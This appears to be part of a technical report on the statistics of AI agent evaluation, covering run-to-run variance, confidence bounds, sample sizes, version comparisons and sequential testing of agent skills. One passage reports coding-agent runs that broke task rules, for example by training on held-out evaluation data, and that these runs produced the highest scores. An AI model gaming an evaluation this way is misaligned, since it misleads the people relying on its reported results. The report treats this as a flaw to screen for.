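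The decline depended heavily on the type of work. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person most of an hour require only four to eight tool calls, so human working time is a poor measure of how long a task is for an agent.

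Khanal and colleagues argue that errors must be positively correlated because success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. For example, Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. If a long task were equivalent to four independent short ones, the model would pass 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but it passed only 22.2%. However, DeepSeek V3 did better than the same calculation predicts, passing 84.8% rather than 74%. Positive correlation would also make success fall more slowly. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed 81% of the time when failures are independent and 90% when failures always coincide. A steeper decline more likely means that the individual steps of long tasks are harder.

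They also report that longer tasks "amplify" variance in the strongest models, and they advise choosing models with high amplification. But this measure compares results across different tasks, not repeated runs of the same task. It also mostly follows from the pass rates. The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, and it is largest when p is 50%. MiniMax M2.5 passed 93.9% of tasks in the two shorter groups and 83.2% in the two longer ones, so p(1 − p) rises by a factor of 2.4, compared with a reported amplification of 2.6. For Qwen3 32B, both figures are 1.26. The advice seems mistaken, since a model that passed 94% of tasks at every length would show no amplification.

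The study is good evidence that agents pass long tasks less often than short ones, but weaker evidence on whether their results also vary more on long tasks. The researchers ran each task three times, so they could have checked whether the same long tasks failed every time, but their tables give average pass rates instead of pass^3, the share of tasks passed on all three runs.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) reports results from two runs of each task. Agents passed simple scheduling tasks, which took about two tool calls, in both runs. They passed 75% of travel bookings, which took more than five calls, both times. This fits the expected pattern but is weak evidence, because the test had only five tasks of each kind and used old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o.

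### Separating hard tasks from unsteady agents

Results can differ because some tasks are harder than others or because the agent is erratic on the same task. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a measure from psychology and medicine, separates the two:

ICC = between-task variance / (between-task variance + within-task variance)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between tasks. The two agents compared earlier have the same average pass rate but different ICCs. Agent A always solves the same half of the tasks, so its ICC is 1, while agent B solves each task half the time, so its ICC is 0.

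In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the ICC of several agents in October 2025. They ran each question 64 times, using all of GAIA and 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. The table compares GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. Its last column gives the chance that two runs of the same question end differently. This is twice the within-task variance, calculated from the published figures.

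| Questions | Model | Pass rate | ICC | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

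On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's ICC was twice as high as GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as more consistent. But two runs of GPT-5 were also twice as likely to disagree as two runs of GPT-4o. GPT-4o failed almost every time, so its results seldom changed. Its ICC was low because it could solve so few of the questions that they hardly differed in difficulty for it.

The reverse happened on FRAMES. GPT-5's ICC was lower partly because its runs disagreed more often, and partly because it did well on most questions, so its scores varied less from question to question. Mustahsan and colleagues say that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves. This seems too strict, because GPT-5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o over 64 runs of the same 50 questions, and its lower ICC does not make that improvement less real. For someone deciding whether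 to rely on an agent, the chance that two runs disagree is probably more informative than the ICC, because it does not depend on how varied the test questions are.

These figures also include some variation from outside the models. The researchers counted any run that took longer than 120 seconds as a failure, so a slow server could cause a failure on a task the model would otherwise have got right. The ICC also tends to be too high with few runs, because luck makes the tasks look more different than they are. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64.

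### When scores barely change

Some agents' scores are much steadier. In *EvoWeb* (2026), agents build 32 web applications and then carry out nine further requests on each. *EvoWeb* ran the whole benchmark three times for each of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.694 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.622 with a standard deviation of 0.007. Both standard deviations are less than one point on a percentage scale. The other five models had standard deviations between 0.014 and 0.043. The paper acknowledges that all of these figures are rough estimates because each model had only three runs.

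*MemCode* (2026) reports a range of 0.84 points over six repeats of a test with 1,540 questions. The system answered questions from stored memories using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, at temperature 0. The large number of questions explains only part of this consistency. If each question had independently had a 78% chance of success in each run, the six scores would typically have spanned about 2.7 points. Most questions must therefore have had the same result nearly every time. Answering a question from memory probably involves fewer decisions than repairing software, so runs have fewer opportunities to diverge.

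Low variation can also be a sign of failure. *SWE-NFI* (2026) tests whether coding agents can improve qualities of software other than its functionality. Over five repeats, the standard deviations of the improvement scores were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4. One agent, which used GPT-4.1, scored exactly 0.0 all five times because it never made a successful improvement.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

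On Princeton's leaderboard, the most accurate agents were also the most consistent between runs, but consistency did not always rise with accuracy. The four most accurate agents passed between 75% and 80% of tasks and had outcome consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87, while the other eleven scored 0.80 or lower. The least accurate agent passed only 16.7% of tasks but still scored 0.80, because an agent that nearly always fails has little room to vary.

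Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, and so vary more from run to run. Their broader consistency score also counts whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money. The most accurate agent scored 0.77, and one that passed only 27.6% of tasks scored 0.76. A shop that only needs refunds to be correct can ignore differences in the steps, but an auditor who has to follow the agent's work may not be able to.

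In *EvoWeb*, the two highest-scoring of the seven models with repeated runs also varied least between runs. Among the other five, higher-scoring models were not always more consistent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored about 0.61, with standard deviations of 0.023 and 0.028, while Haiku 4.5 scored 0.377 with a standard deviation of 0.014.

How hard the tasks are for the agent may explain much of this. Agents tend to give consistent results on tasks that are easy for them or far beyond them, and inconsistent results on those in between. GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, which it answered fairly reliably. It was less consistent than GPT-4o on the hardest, which GPT-4o could hardly ever answer and GPT-5 answered a little under half the time. A company that replaces its agent with a stronger one can therefore expect more consistent results on its easier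 existing tasks, but if it gives the new agent harder work, the results may vary as much as before, or more.

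## How many runs a pass rate needs

Suppose the refund agent passes the Davis task in all five test runs. The estimated pass rate is 100%, but an agent that fails one run in four would also pass five times in a row about 24% of the time. A tester who wants to claim a pass rate of at least 90% or 99% therefore needs to know how many runs would support that claim.

### When every run passes

As with pass^k, n independent runs of a task with pass rate p all pass with probability pⁿ. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The lowest value that survives is the solution of pⁿ = 0.05:

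lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If every run passes, the bound is 5% after one run, 37% after three, 55% after five and 74% after ten. So the tester with five passes can claim only that the agent passes the Davis task at least 55% of the time.

The 95% means that if testers apply the method to many agents, the bound will exceed the true pass rate in at most 5% of cases. The probability that this particular agent's pass rate is above 55% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on how common good and bad agents were before the test.

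*Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items* (Benedict, 1968) examined how much this matters for devices destroyed by testing. Benedict assumed that all pass rates between 0 and 1 were equally likely beforehand, which changes the exponent from 1/n to 1/(n + 1). After five passes in five tests, the pass rate then has a 95% probability of being above 61%, compared with the 55% bound from the 1/n exponent, and its mean is 6/7, or 86%. The gap between the two bounds shrinks as n grows, and Benedict concluded that engineers could keep using the simpler equation, which came from telephone engineers in the 1920s.

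Benedict's report also notes that the same five clean tests support a claim of 50% reliability with 97% confidence, 80% with 67% confidence, or 87% with 50% confidence. A vendor could honestly report any of these, so a pass rate means little without its confidence level.

### Run counts for common claims

To claim with 95% confidence that the pass rate is at least p, a tester who allows no failures needs n passing runs, with n large enough that pⁿ is at most 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln p. If the tester allows one failure, the probability of at most one failure, pⁿ + npⁿ⁻¹(1 − p), must be at most 0.05, so n must be larger. The table gives the smallest number of runs for each claim.

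| Claimed pass rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| at least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| at least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| at least 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The first column follows the rule of three. Let f be the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs, which solves (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = −2.996. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 1%, and lowering that bound tenfold takes ten times as many runs.

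In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written requirements into a formal modelling language, and a checking program sent back errors until none remained. All 604 cases eventually passed, although only 51% had passed at the first attempt. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 3/604, or 0.5%, and the exact formula gives the same figure to one decimal place.

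Drug researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The 3 applies at 95% confidence and becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. Lower confidence therefore requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies in simulation, certifies a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence with 45 runs without a failure, while 95% confidence would require 59.

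The number of runs also depends on how the bound is defined. *AgentAssay* uses the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval in its proof, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Supporting a claim of a 95% pass rate then takes 72 runs without a failure. This is stricter than the paper's stated goal of passing an inadequate agent at most 5% of the time.

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true pass rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of passing 59 runs without a failure. The chance rises to 76% if the tester makes 93 runs and allows one failure, and to 93% if the tester makes 153 runs and allows up to three. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% has about a 5% chance of passing each of these three tests.

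Nuclear engineers face the same choice when they run a safety simulation many times with varied inputs. The highest result of 59 simulations exceeds the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence, but usually by a wide margin. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found an average overestimate of 41% in its test case. Taking the fourth-highest of 153 results reduced this to 21%, and the paper recommended the larger number of simulations. A buyer who expects an agent to be good but imperfect has a similar reason to do more runs and allow a few failures.

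The tester has to fix both the number of runs and the number of failures allowed before starting. Someone who plans 59 clean runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 93 runs gives the agent a second chance to pass. With this approach, an agent with a true pass rate of 95% would pass the test about 7.5% of the time.

### Intervals for small samples

When some runs fail, testers usually report an interval around the estimated pass rate. The most common method treats the estimate as if it followed a normal distribution, or bell curve:

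p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Here p̂ is the share of runs that passed. The formula works well for thousands of results but can give nonsense for ten. If the agent passes nine runs out of ten, the interval is 71% to 109%. If it passes all ten, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that ten runs can prove the agent never fails.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals by drawing true pass rates at random between 0 and 1, simulating sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results for each, and counting how often each type of interval contained the true rate. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell curve for large samples.) The normal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 results, and less often with smaller samples. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed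 results, also fell short, because resampling ten passes can never produce a failure.

They recommend two alternatives that are equally easy to compute. The Wilson interval pulls the estimate towards 50%, and more strongly when n is small. With z = 1.96, it is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The other is Bayesian and, like Benedict, starts by assuming that all pass rates are equally likely. After c passes in n runs, the pass rate follows a Beta(1 + c, 1 + n − c) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. An exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

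| Method | 9 passes in 10 runs | 10 passes in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 71.4% to 108.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 59.6% to 98.2% | 72.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian (Beta) | 58.7% to 97.7% | 71.5% to 99.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 55.5% to 99.7% | 69.2% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues prefer the first two replacements to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. This seems right for describing an agent's performance. But their main experiment averages coverage over all pass rates from 0 to 1 and draws those rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumes. They also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. Good average coverage is less reassuring to someone certifying an agent, who cares mostly about rates just below the threshold. For example, 52 clean runs are enough to support a 95% claim under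 a one-sided Wilson bound, but an agent with a true rate of 95% has a 6.9% chance of producing them. For a claim of "at least 95%", the exact method, which requires 59 clean runs, is probably the better choice.

### More runs or more tasks

So far n has counted runs of a single task. To make a claim about the average pass rate over all customers' requests, a tester can run each of 59 randomly chosen tasks once. If all 59 pass, the same formula supports a claim that the average is at least 95%.

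Repeating each of those tasks five times gives 295 runs. If all 295 pass, the tester can claim nearly 99% for those 59 tasks. But there may be other tasks that the agent always fails, and the tester has still sampled only 59, so the claim about new tasks stays close to 95%.

Average scores below 100% follow the same logic. With N tasks and m runs of each, the standard error of the score, or its typical distance from the agent's true average, is roughly given by:

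(standard error)² = between-task variance / N + within-task variance / (N × m)

Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part of the error, while adding tasks reduces the between-task part as well. For example, Bjarnason and colleagues ran DeepSWE-preview ten times on 500 tasks, and it averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. A single pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226, so the standard error for one run per task is √(0.226/500), or 2.1 points. The within-task part is the observed 1.5 points. Since 2.1² − 1.5² is about 1.5², the between-task part is also about 1.5 points, and more runs of the same tasks would not reduce it.

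| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 500 | 2.1 points |
| 500 tasks, 2 runs each | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 500 tasks, 10 runs each | 5,000 | 1.6 points |
| 500 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1.5 points |

One run on each of 1,000 tasks is thus about as precise as unlimited runs on each of 500. The floor of 1.5 points is approximate because it depends on a deviation estimated from only ten full runs of the benchmark. DeepSWE-preview's results on individual tasks (five runs would include both successes and failures on 37.4% of them) imply a slightly smaller deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, which would raise the floor to 1.6 or 1.7.

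The floor applies only when the 500 tasks stand for a larger population. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions from generalized accuracy across the broader population of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the between-task term disappears, so ten runs per task would cut DeepSWE-preview's standard error from 1.5 points to about 0.5. A developer who reruns the same test suite every week may need only benchmark accuracy, but a buyer almost always needs generalized accuracy.

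### The ceiling on what repetition can gain

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two variances for 16 models. Each model solved 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode five times with each of two prompts, and the site's own judge decided whether the code passed. From these results they calculated a "variance ceiling", the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score:

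ceiling = 1 + within-task variance / between-task variance

The median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71, after two models with inconsistent settings were excluded. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repetition would narrow it by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because, on average, models got the same result, pass or fail, in all five runs on about 80% of the problems.

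The study also shows that treating all the runs as independent results gives an interval of the wrong width. With the more detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% over 495 runs on 99 problems. Pooling those runs gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct interval for new problems is 18.2 points wide, because the runs cover only 99 problems. For the fixed set of 99, it is 4.1 points wide, because the difficulty of the problems no longer adds uncertainty. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

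Zhou and colleagues tested single answers at a temperature of 0.3, and they warn that their figures may not apply to agents that use tools. Published results make it possible to work out the ceiling for a few agents:

| Agent and test | Pass rate | Ceiling | Largest narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agent, 50 tasks | 87% | 1.08 | 4% |
| Devstral 2 in nano-agent, 500 tasks | 63.5% | about 1.35 | 14% |
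| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 19.5% | about 1.5 | 19% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, 500 tasks | 34.4% | 1.6 to 2.0 | 20% to 29% |

The first row comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), in which a computer-use agent earned full credit on 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and never earned it on six others. Only two tasks had mixed results, so repeating the test added almost nothing to the precision of the score. The small coding agent comes from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026). For 65% of its tasks, it failed all eight runs, and variation between runs of the same task made up 34% of the total variance.

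*AgentLens* (2026) found much more variation in a test with 32 scenarios. Over five runs, the agent always passed 15 of them, always failed one and had mixed results on 16. The paper calls the unstable scenarios a small set, although they are half of the total. The test used GLM-5.1, a mid-range model chosen to expose such variation. For an agent like this, repeated runs would make the score considerably more precise.

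Whether to repeat also depends on what a new task costs. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs per task for a given budget:

best m = √[(within-task variance / between-task variance) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run)]

On their benchmark, repeating runs becomes worthwhile when writing and checking a new task costs more than about 3.5 times as much as one run. If it costs 25 times as much, the formula gives two or three runs per task for their typical model and four or five for DeepSWE-preview.

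They recommend a pilot with two or three runs per task, mainly to estimate the two variances, which a single run cannot separate. Such a pilot gives only a rough estimate of the ceiling. With two runs, the error averaged about 0.26, which is large next to a median ceiling of 1.34. The ceiling also concerns only the precision of an average score, not how dependably the agent handles a single task such as Davis's.

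### Shared faults, changing models and unrepresentative tasks

All these calculations assume that runs are independent. Suppose a tester makes 60 runs in 12 batches of five, and a fault in the test server, such as an outdated copy of the shop's database, would affect every run in a batch. In the worst case, the runs in a batch always pass or fail together, so 60 clean runs give only as much information as 12 independent runs, and the lower bound on the pass rate falls from 95% to 78%.

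The 604 clean translations may overlap in a similar way. They come from running written prompts through four models, so there are only 151 prompts if every model received every prompt. If a difficult prompt would make all four models fail, the effective sample size is 151, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2%.

Tasks can also share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants with different details. One hundred problems from 100 templates gave a score with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the hundred problems came from only ten templates, the deviation was 9.2 points, because a model that can solve one variant can usually solve the others. Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases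 the variance:

design effect = 1 + (V − 1)ρ

V is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. ρ was 0.74 for the mathematics templates. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, but ρ was only about 0.03 for a typical agent. Even so, the design effect would be about 2.4 if the tasks were spread evenly over the projects. DeepSWE-preview's standard error would then rise from 2.1 points to about 3.3 points if its score were used to estimate how it would perform on other projects. The tasks in τ-bench's retail test all involve one shop and one policy, so they may have the same problem.

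The pass rate may also change over time. If it drifts during the test but runs are independent, the bound for clean runs still holds for the average over the test period, but not for the following week. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) found daily and weekly cycles in the performance of a fixed model, so a test that runs overnight may not represent performance in the middle of a working day. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) compared a low and a high reasoning setting of the same hosted models on four dates about two weeks apart. The gap between them changed, mostly because results at the low setting changed.

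Larger changes can happen suddenly. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models for 18 months on one task, predicting an electrical property of materials. On 20 November 2024, a change at the provider substantially altered the size of one model's typical error within a day. If the refund agent's model changes like this after 59 clean runs, the tester has to start again. Such changes are at least easier to notice if the tester spreads the runs over several days and records the model version and dates.

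Finally, the tasks must resemble the work the agent will do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists this as a separate condition from having enough data, and more runs cannot make up for unrepresentative tasks. Suppose the shop's test tasks cover only the kinds of request that make up 80% of its customers' messages, and the agent passes 59 randomly chosen ones. The shop can claim a pass rate of at least 95% on those kinds of request. Across all its customers' messages, it can claim only 76%, because the agent might fail every request of the kinds the test left out.

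## Comparing versions and deciding again and again

A developer who has rewritten the refund agent's instructions may want to show that its pass rate on the Davis task has risen from 90% to 95%. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting this one (the statistical power). If the developer knew the old pass rate exactly, about 240 runs of the new version would be enough. But the old rate is also an estimate subject to chance, so the comparison takes about 430 runs of each version, or 860 in total.

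### How many benchmark passes a comparison needs

The same calculation works for benchmark scores. Suppose an agent's score varies between benchmark passes with a standard deviation of σ. The average of n passes then has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two versions' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

At 5% significance, the developer reports a difference only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true gap δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Solving for n gives the number of benchmark passes each version needs:

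n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their tests of coding agents:

| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Halving the gap a developer wants to detect between two versions quadruples the number of benchmark passes needed. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 passes per version, or 15 for 95% power. Detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 passes per version, which on the benchmark's 500 tasks means 36,000 runs for the two versions together.

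A developer who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs slightly more passes than these numbers indicate, for example about ten instead of nine. An entry of 1 is usable only if earlier tests have established σ, because variation can't be estimated from a single pass. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Eleven of the twelve sets of scores in the study were consistent with one, although this is a weak check with only ten scores per set.

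### Running both versions on the same tasks

Two versions should attempt the same tasks, so that neither gets an easier set. DeepSWE-preview's score on 500 tasks had a standard error of 2.1 points, and about half of the variance came from the choice of tasks. If two versions each ran once on a different set of 500, the gap between them would have a standard error of 2.1 × √2, or 3.0 points. On the same 500 tasks, differences in difficulty cancel out if the same tasks are hard for both versions. Only the run-to-run variation of 1.5 points remains, and the standard error of the gap falls to 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. With different sets, the developer would need twice as many tasks to get the same precision. The benefit of using the same tasks is smaller if the new version is better at some and worse at others.

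With one run per task and version, the tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't show which is better, so McNemar's test counts only the tasks on which they disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Suppose the new version passes 60 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 40 that the old one passes. On 500 tasks this is a gain of 4 percentage points, but 100 tosses of a fair coin split at least this unevenly 5.7% of the time, so the result just misses significance at the usual 5% level. Disagreements are also common without any change to the agent. Judging by its run-to-run variation, two runs of DeepSWE-preview on the benchmark would disagree on roughly 100 of the 500 tasks.

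Large improvements are much easier to establish. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) tested five coding agents on the same 300 software issues, with and without an automatically generated account of how the program fails. With the model Claude Haiku 4.5, the diagnosis raised the share of issues resolved from 48.5% to 70.9%. The agents resolved about 11 new issues for every one they no longer resolved. With a second model, Qwen3.5, each agent ran three times in each condition, and every run with the diagnosis resolved significantly more issues than every run without it.

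They also gave agents the diagnosis of a different issue from the same software project. This made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content of the diagnosis, not from the longer prompt. The diagnoses rely on tests that reproduce the failure, which a developer with a new bug report may not have. But an agent that could already run those tests gained the most.

### Picking the best output and ranking the agents

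Most differences between competing agents are smaller than this. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 584 runs of coding agents on a single task. Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and had to improve it. The researchers measured the resulting program's AUC on a million flights that the agent never saw. AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

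The main experiment combined three scaffolds with two models to make six agents, and ran each agent 52 times. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent was larger, at 0.0107. In a comparison of two scaffolds on the same model with three runs of each, the weaker scaffold would score higher 28% to 44% of the time.

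By the formula above, with its constant rounded up to 16, telling the best scaffold from the worst on the same model would take between 39 and 113 runs of each, depending on the model. These figures use the widest gaps that the researchers observed. A full ranking would take more runs because it would also have to separate agents that are closer together. A ranking of scaffolds on one model also may not hold for another. OpenCode had the highest average on GLM-5.3 Flash and the lowest on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash.

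A model with a clearly higher average score can still score lower in a single run. The three scaffolds scored 0.0091 higher on average with GLM-5.3 than with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, a gap of more than seven standard errors. If someone ran each model once, the smaller one would still score higher 28% of the time.

But a team that only wants a better program can get one from a few runs. The researchers calculated what would happen if a team ran an agent three times, rejected any program that broke the rules, and kept the one that scored best on 100,000 flights set aside for the comparison. The median score on the unseen flights was 0.0081 higher than with a single attempt, and ten attempts increased that gain to 0.0136. The lowest scores improved the most, so extra attempts mainly protect against an unlucky run.

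Selection needs fewer runs than ranking agents does, because the team only has to compare three finished programs. The team can measure each program precisely, since the scoring error on a million flights is only about 0.0005. To rank agents, it would have to estimate each agent's average over all the runs it might make, and a single run can be far from that average. Variation between runs makes ranking harder but selection more worthwhile, since a second attempt can help only if runs produce programs of different quality.

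Selecting the better outputs requires a reliable way to score them all and the freedom to discard the rest. A team that commissions a program usually has both, unlike the refund agent's customers.

The team must also check whether any runs broke the rules before it looks at the scores. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment did so, for instance by training the program on the flights set aside for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Selection can also favour programs that suit only the data used to choose them. On flights from the following year, the advantage of three attempts over one shrank from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The study covers only one task, and the researchers devised the selection rule after scoring the runs, so the size of the benefit may differ elsewhere.

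### Stopping when the results look good

A developer may check the results as they come in and stop as soon as the new version is significantly ahead, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck, so the risk of a false positive rises well above 5%.

Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, studied this problem for registries of agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads when a task calls for it. To decide whether to list a skill, a registry can run an agent with and without it on many variants of a task, which a program generates. The researchers simulated thousands of such exams for useless skills and counted how often each decision rule admitted one. The last column shows what happened when the results without the skill came from an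 older version of the model:

| Rule | Both sets of runs made together | Old results reused |
|---|---|---|
| t-test, once, after 137 variants | 4.9% | 65.4% |
| t-test after every variant | 32.0% | 98.7% |
| 95% interval, checked every ten variants | 18.1% | 96.8% |
| Betting test | 2.7% | 66.3% |

Under other assumptions about the tasks, the repeated t-test admitted 20.0% to 34.5% of useless skills, and the repeated interval admitted 9.7% to 19.9%.

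The betting test is a sequential test, which remains valid however often the tester checks the results. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each variant, bets part of it that the agent will do better with the skill. Suppose the bet is always a quarter of the current stake. If the agent passes only with the skill, the bet wins and the stake is multiplied by 1.25. If it passes only without the skill, the bet loses and the stake is multiplied by 0.75. Otherwise the stake stays the same. The registry admits the skill once the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 5% significance. Fourteen wins in a row are enough, because 1.25¹⁴ is 22.7. Ten wins and four losses bring the stake only to 2.9.

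If the skill is useless, wins and losses are equally likely, so the game is fair and the stake stays at 1 on average. A useless skill's stake therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, say 6%, a player who stopped at 20 would finish with an average of at least 0.06 × 20, or 1.2, which is impossible in a fair game. This limit holds for any number of variants or looks, so the tester can stop at any time.

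The size of the bet affects only how quickly the test detects a useful skill. Large bets suit skills that nearly always help, while small bets suit those with a modest effect. The researchers divide the starting stake among many bet sizes, so the registry doesn't have to guess the effect in advance. They also add a second bet that the skill improves the pass rate by less than five points. If this bet succeeds, the exam ends early, which reduces the average number of variants used to test a useless skill from 570 to 362.

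Sequential testing does not always need fewer variants than a fixed test. To detect a 10-point improvement with 80% power, the betting test, which can stop early, used an average of 148 variants when the skill helped and 227 when it was useless, while a fixed test used 137 in both cases. A registry that expects mostly useless skills would therefore use more variants with the betting test. At 95% power, the betting test needed 167 variants for a helpful skill and the fixed test needed 239.

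In the simulation that reused old results, the provider had improved the model since the first set of runs, so an agent with a useless skill did better than the old agent without it. Every rule therefore admitted most useless skills, and no choice of test would have corrected for this. A developer who compares today's version with last month's score takes the same risk, and can avoid it by running both versions during the same period.

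### Many candidates and repeated submissions

A registry that tests hundreds of skills can admit many useless ones even if the test is valid for each skill. If only 6 of every 100 skills help, about 5 of the 94 useless ones will pass at 5% significance, almost as many as the useful ones. In a simulated registry of this kind, 52% of the skills that passed an ordinary fixed test were useless. The share was 35% with the betting test, because that test admits fewer than 5% of useless skills.

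The false discovery rate is the expected share of admitted skills that are useless. Chettupalli and Dingari control it with e-LOND, a method that sets a significance level for each exam when the exam starts. The level falls as the registry runs more exams and rises each time the registry admits a skill. In simulations where 80% of skills were useless, testing every skill at a 5% significance level gave a false discovery rate of 10.1%. e-LOND reduced the rate to 0.1%, but it also reduced the share of helpful skills admitted from 95% to 82%.

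Authors can also resubmit a skill after a light edit. A useless skill with a 2.7% chance of passing each exam has a 42% chance (1 − 0.973²⁰) of passing at least one of 20. The simulation gave 12.7% after five submissions and 42.4% after 20. Under a rule that repeatedly checks a 95% interval, it gave 98.1% after 20.

The correction divides the permitted 5% among all the attempts an author may ever make. The first attempt gets a level of 2.2%, the second 0.7%, the third 0.4%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. With this rule, a useless skill had a 2.4% chance of passing within 20 submissions.

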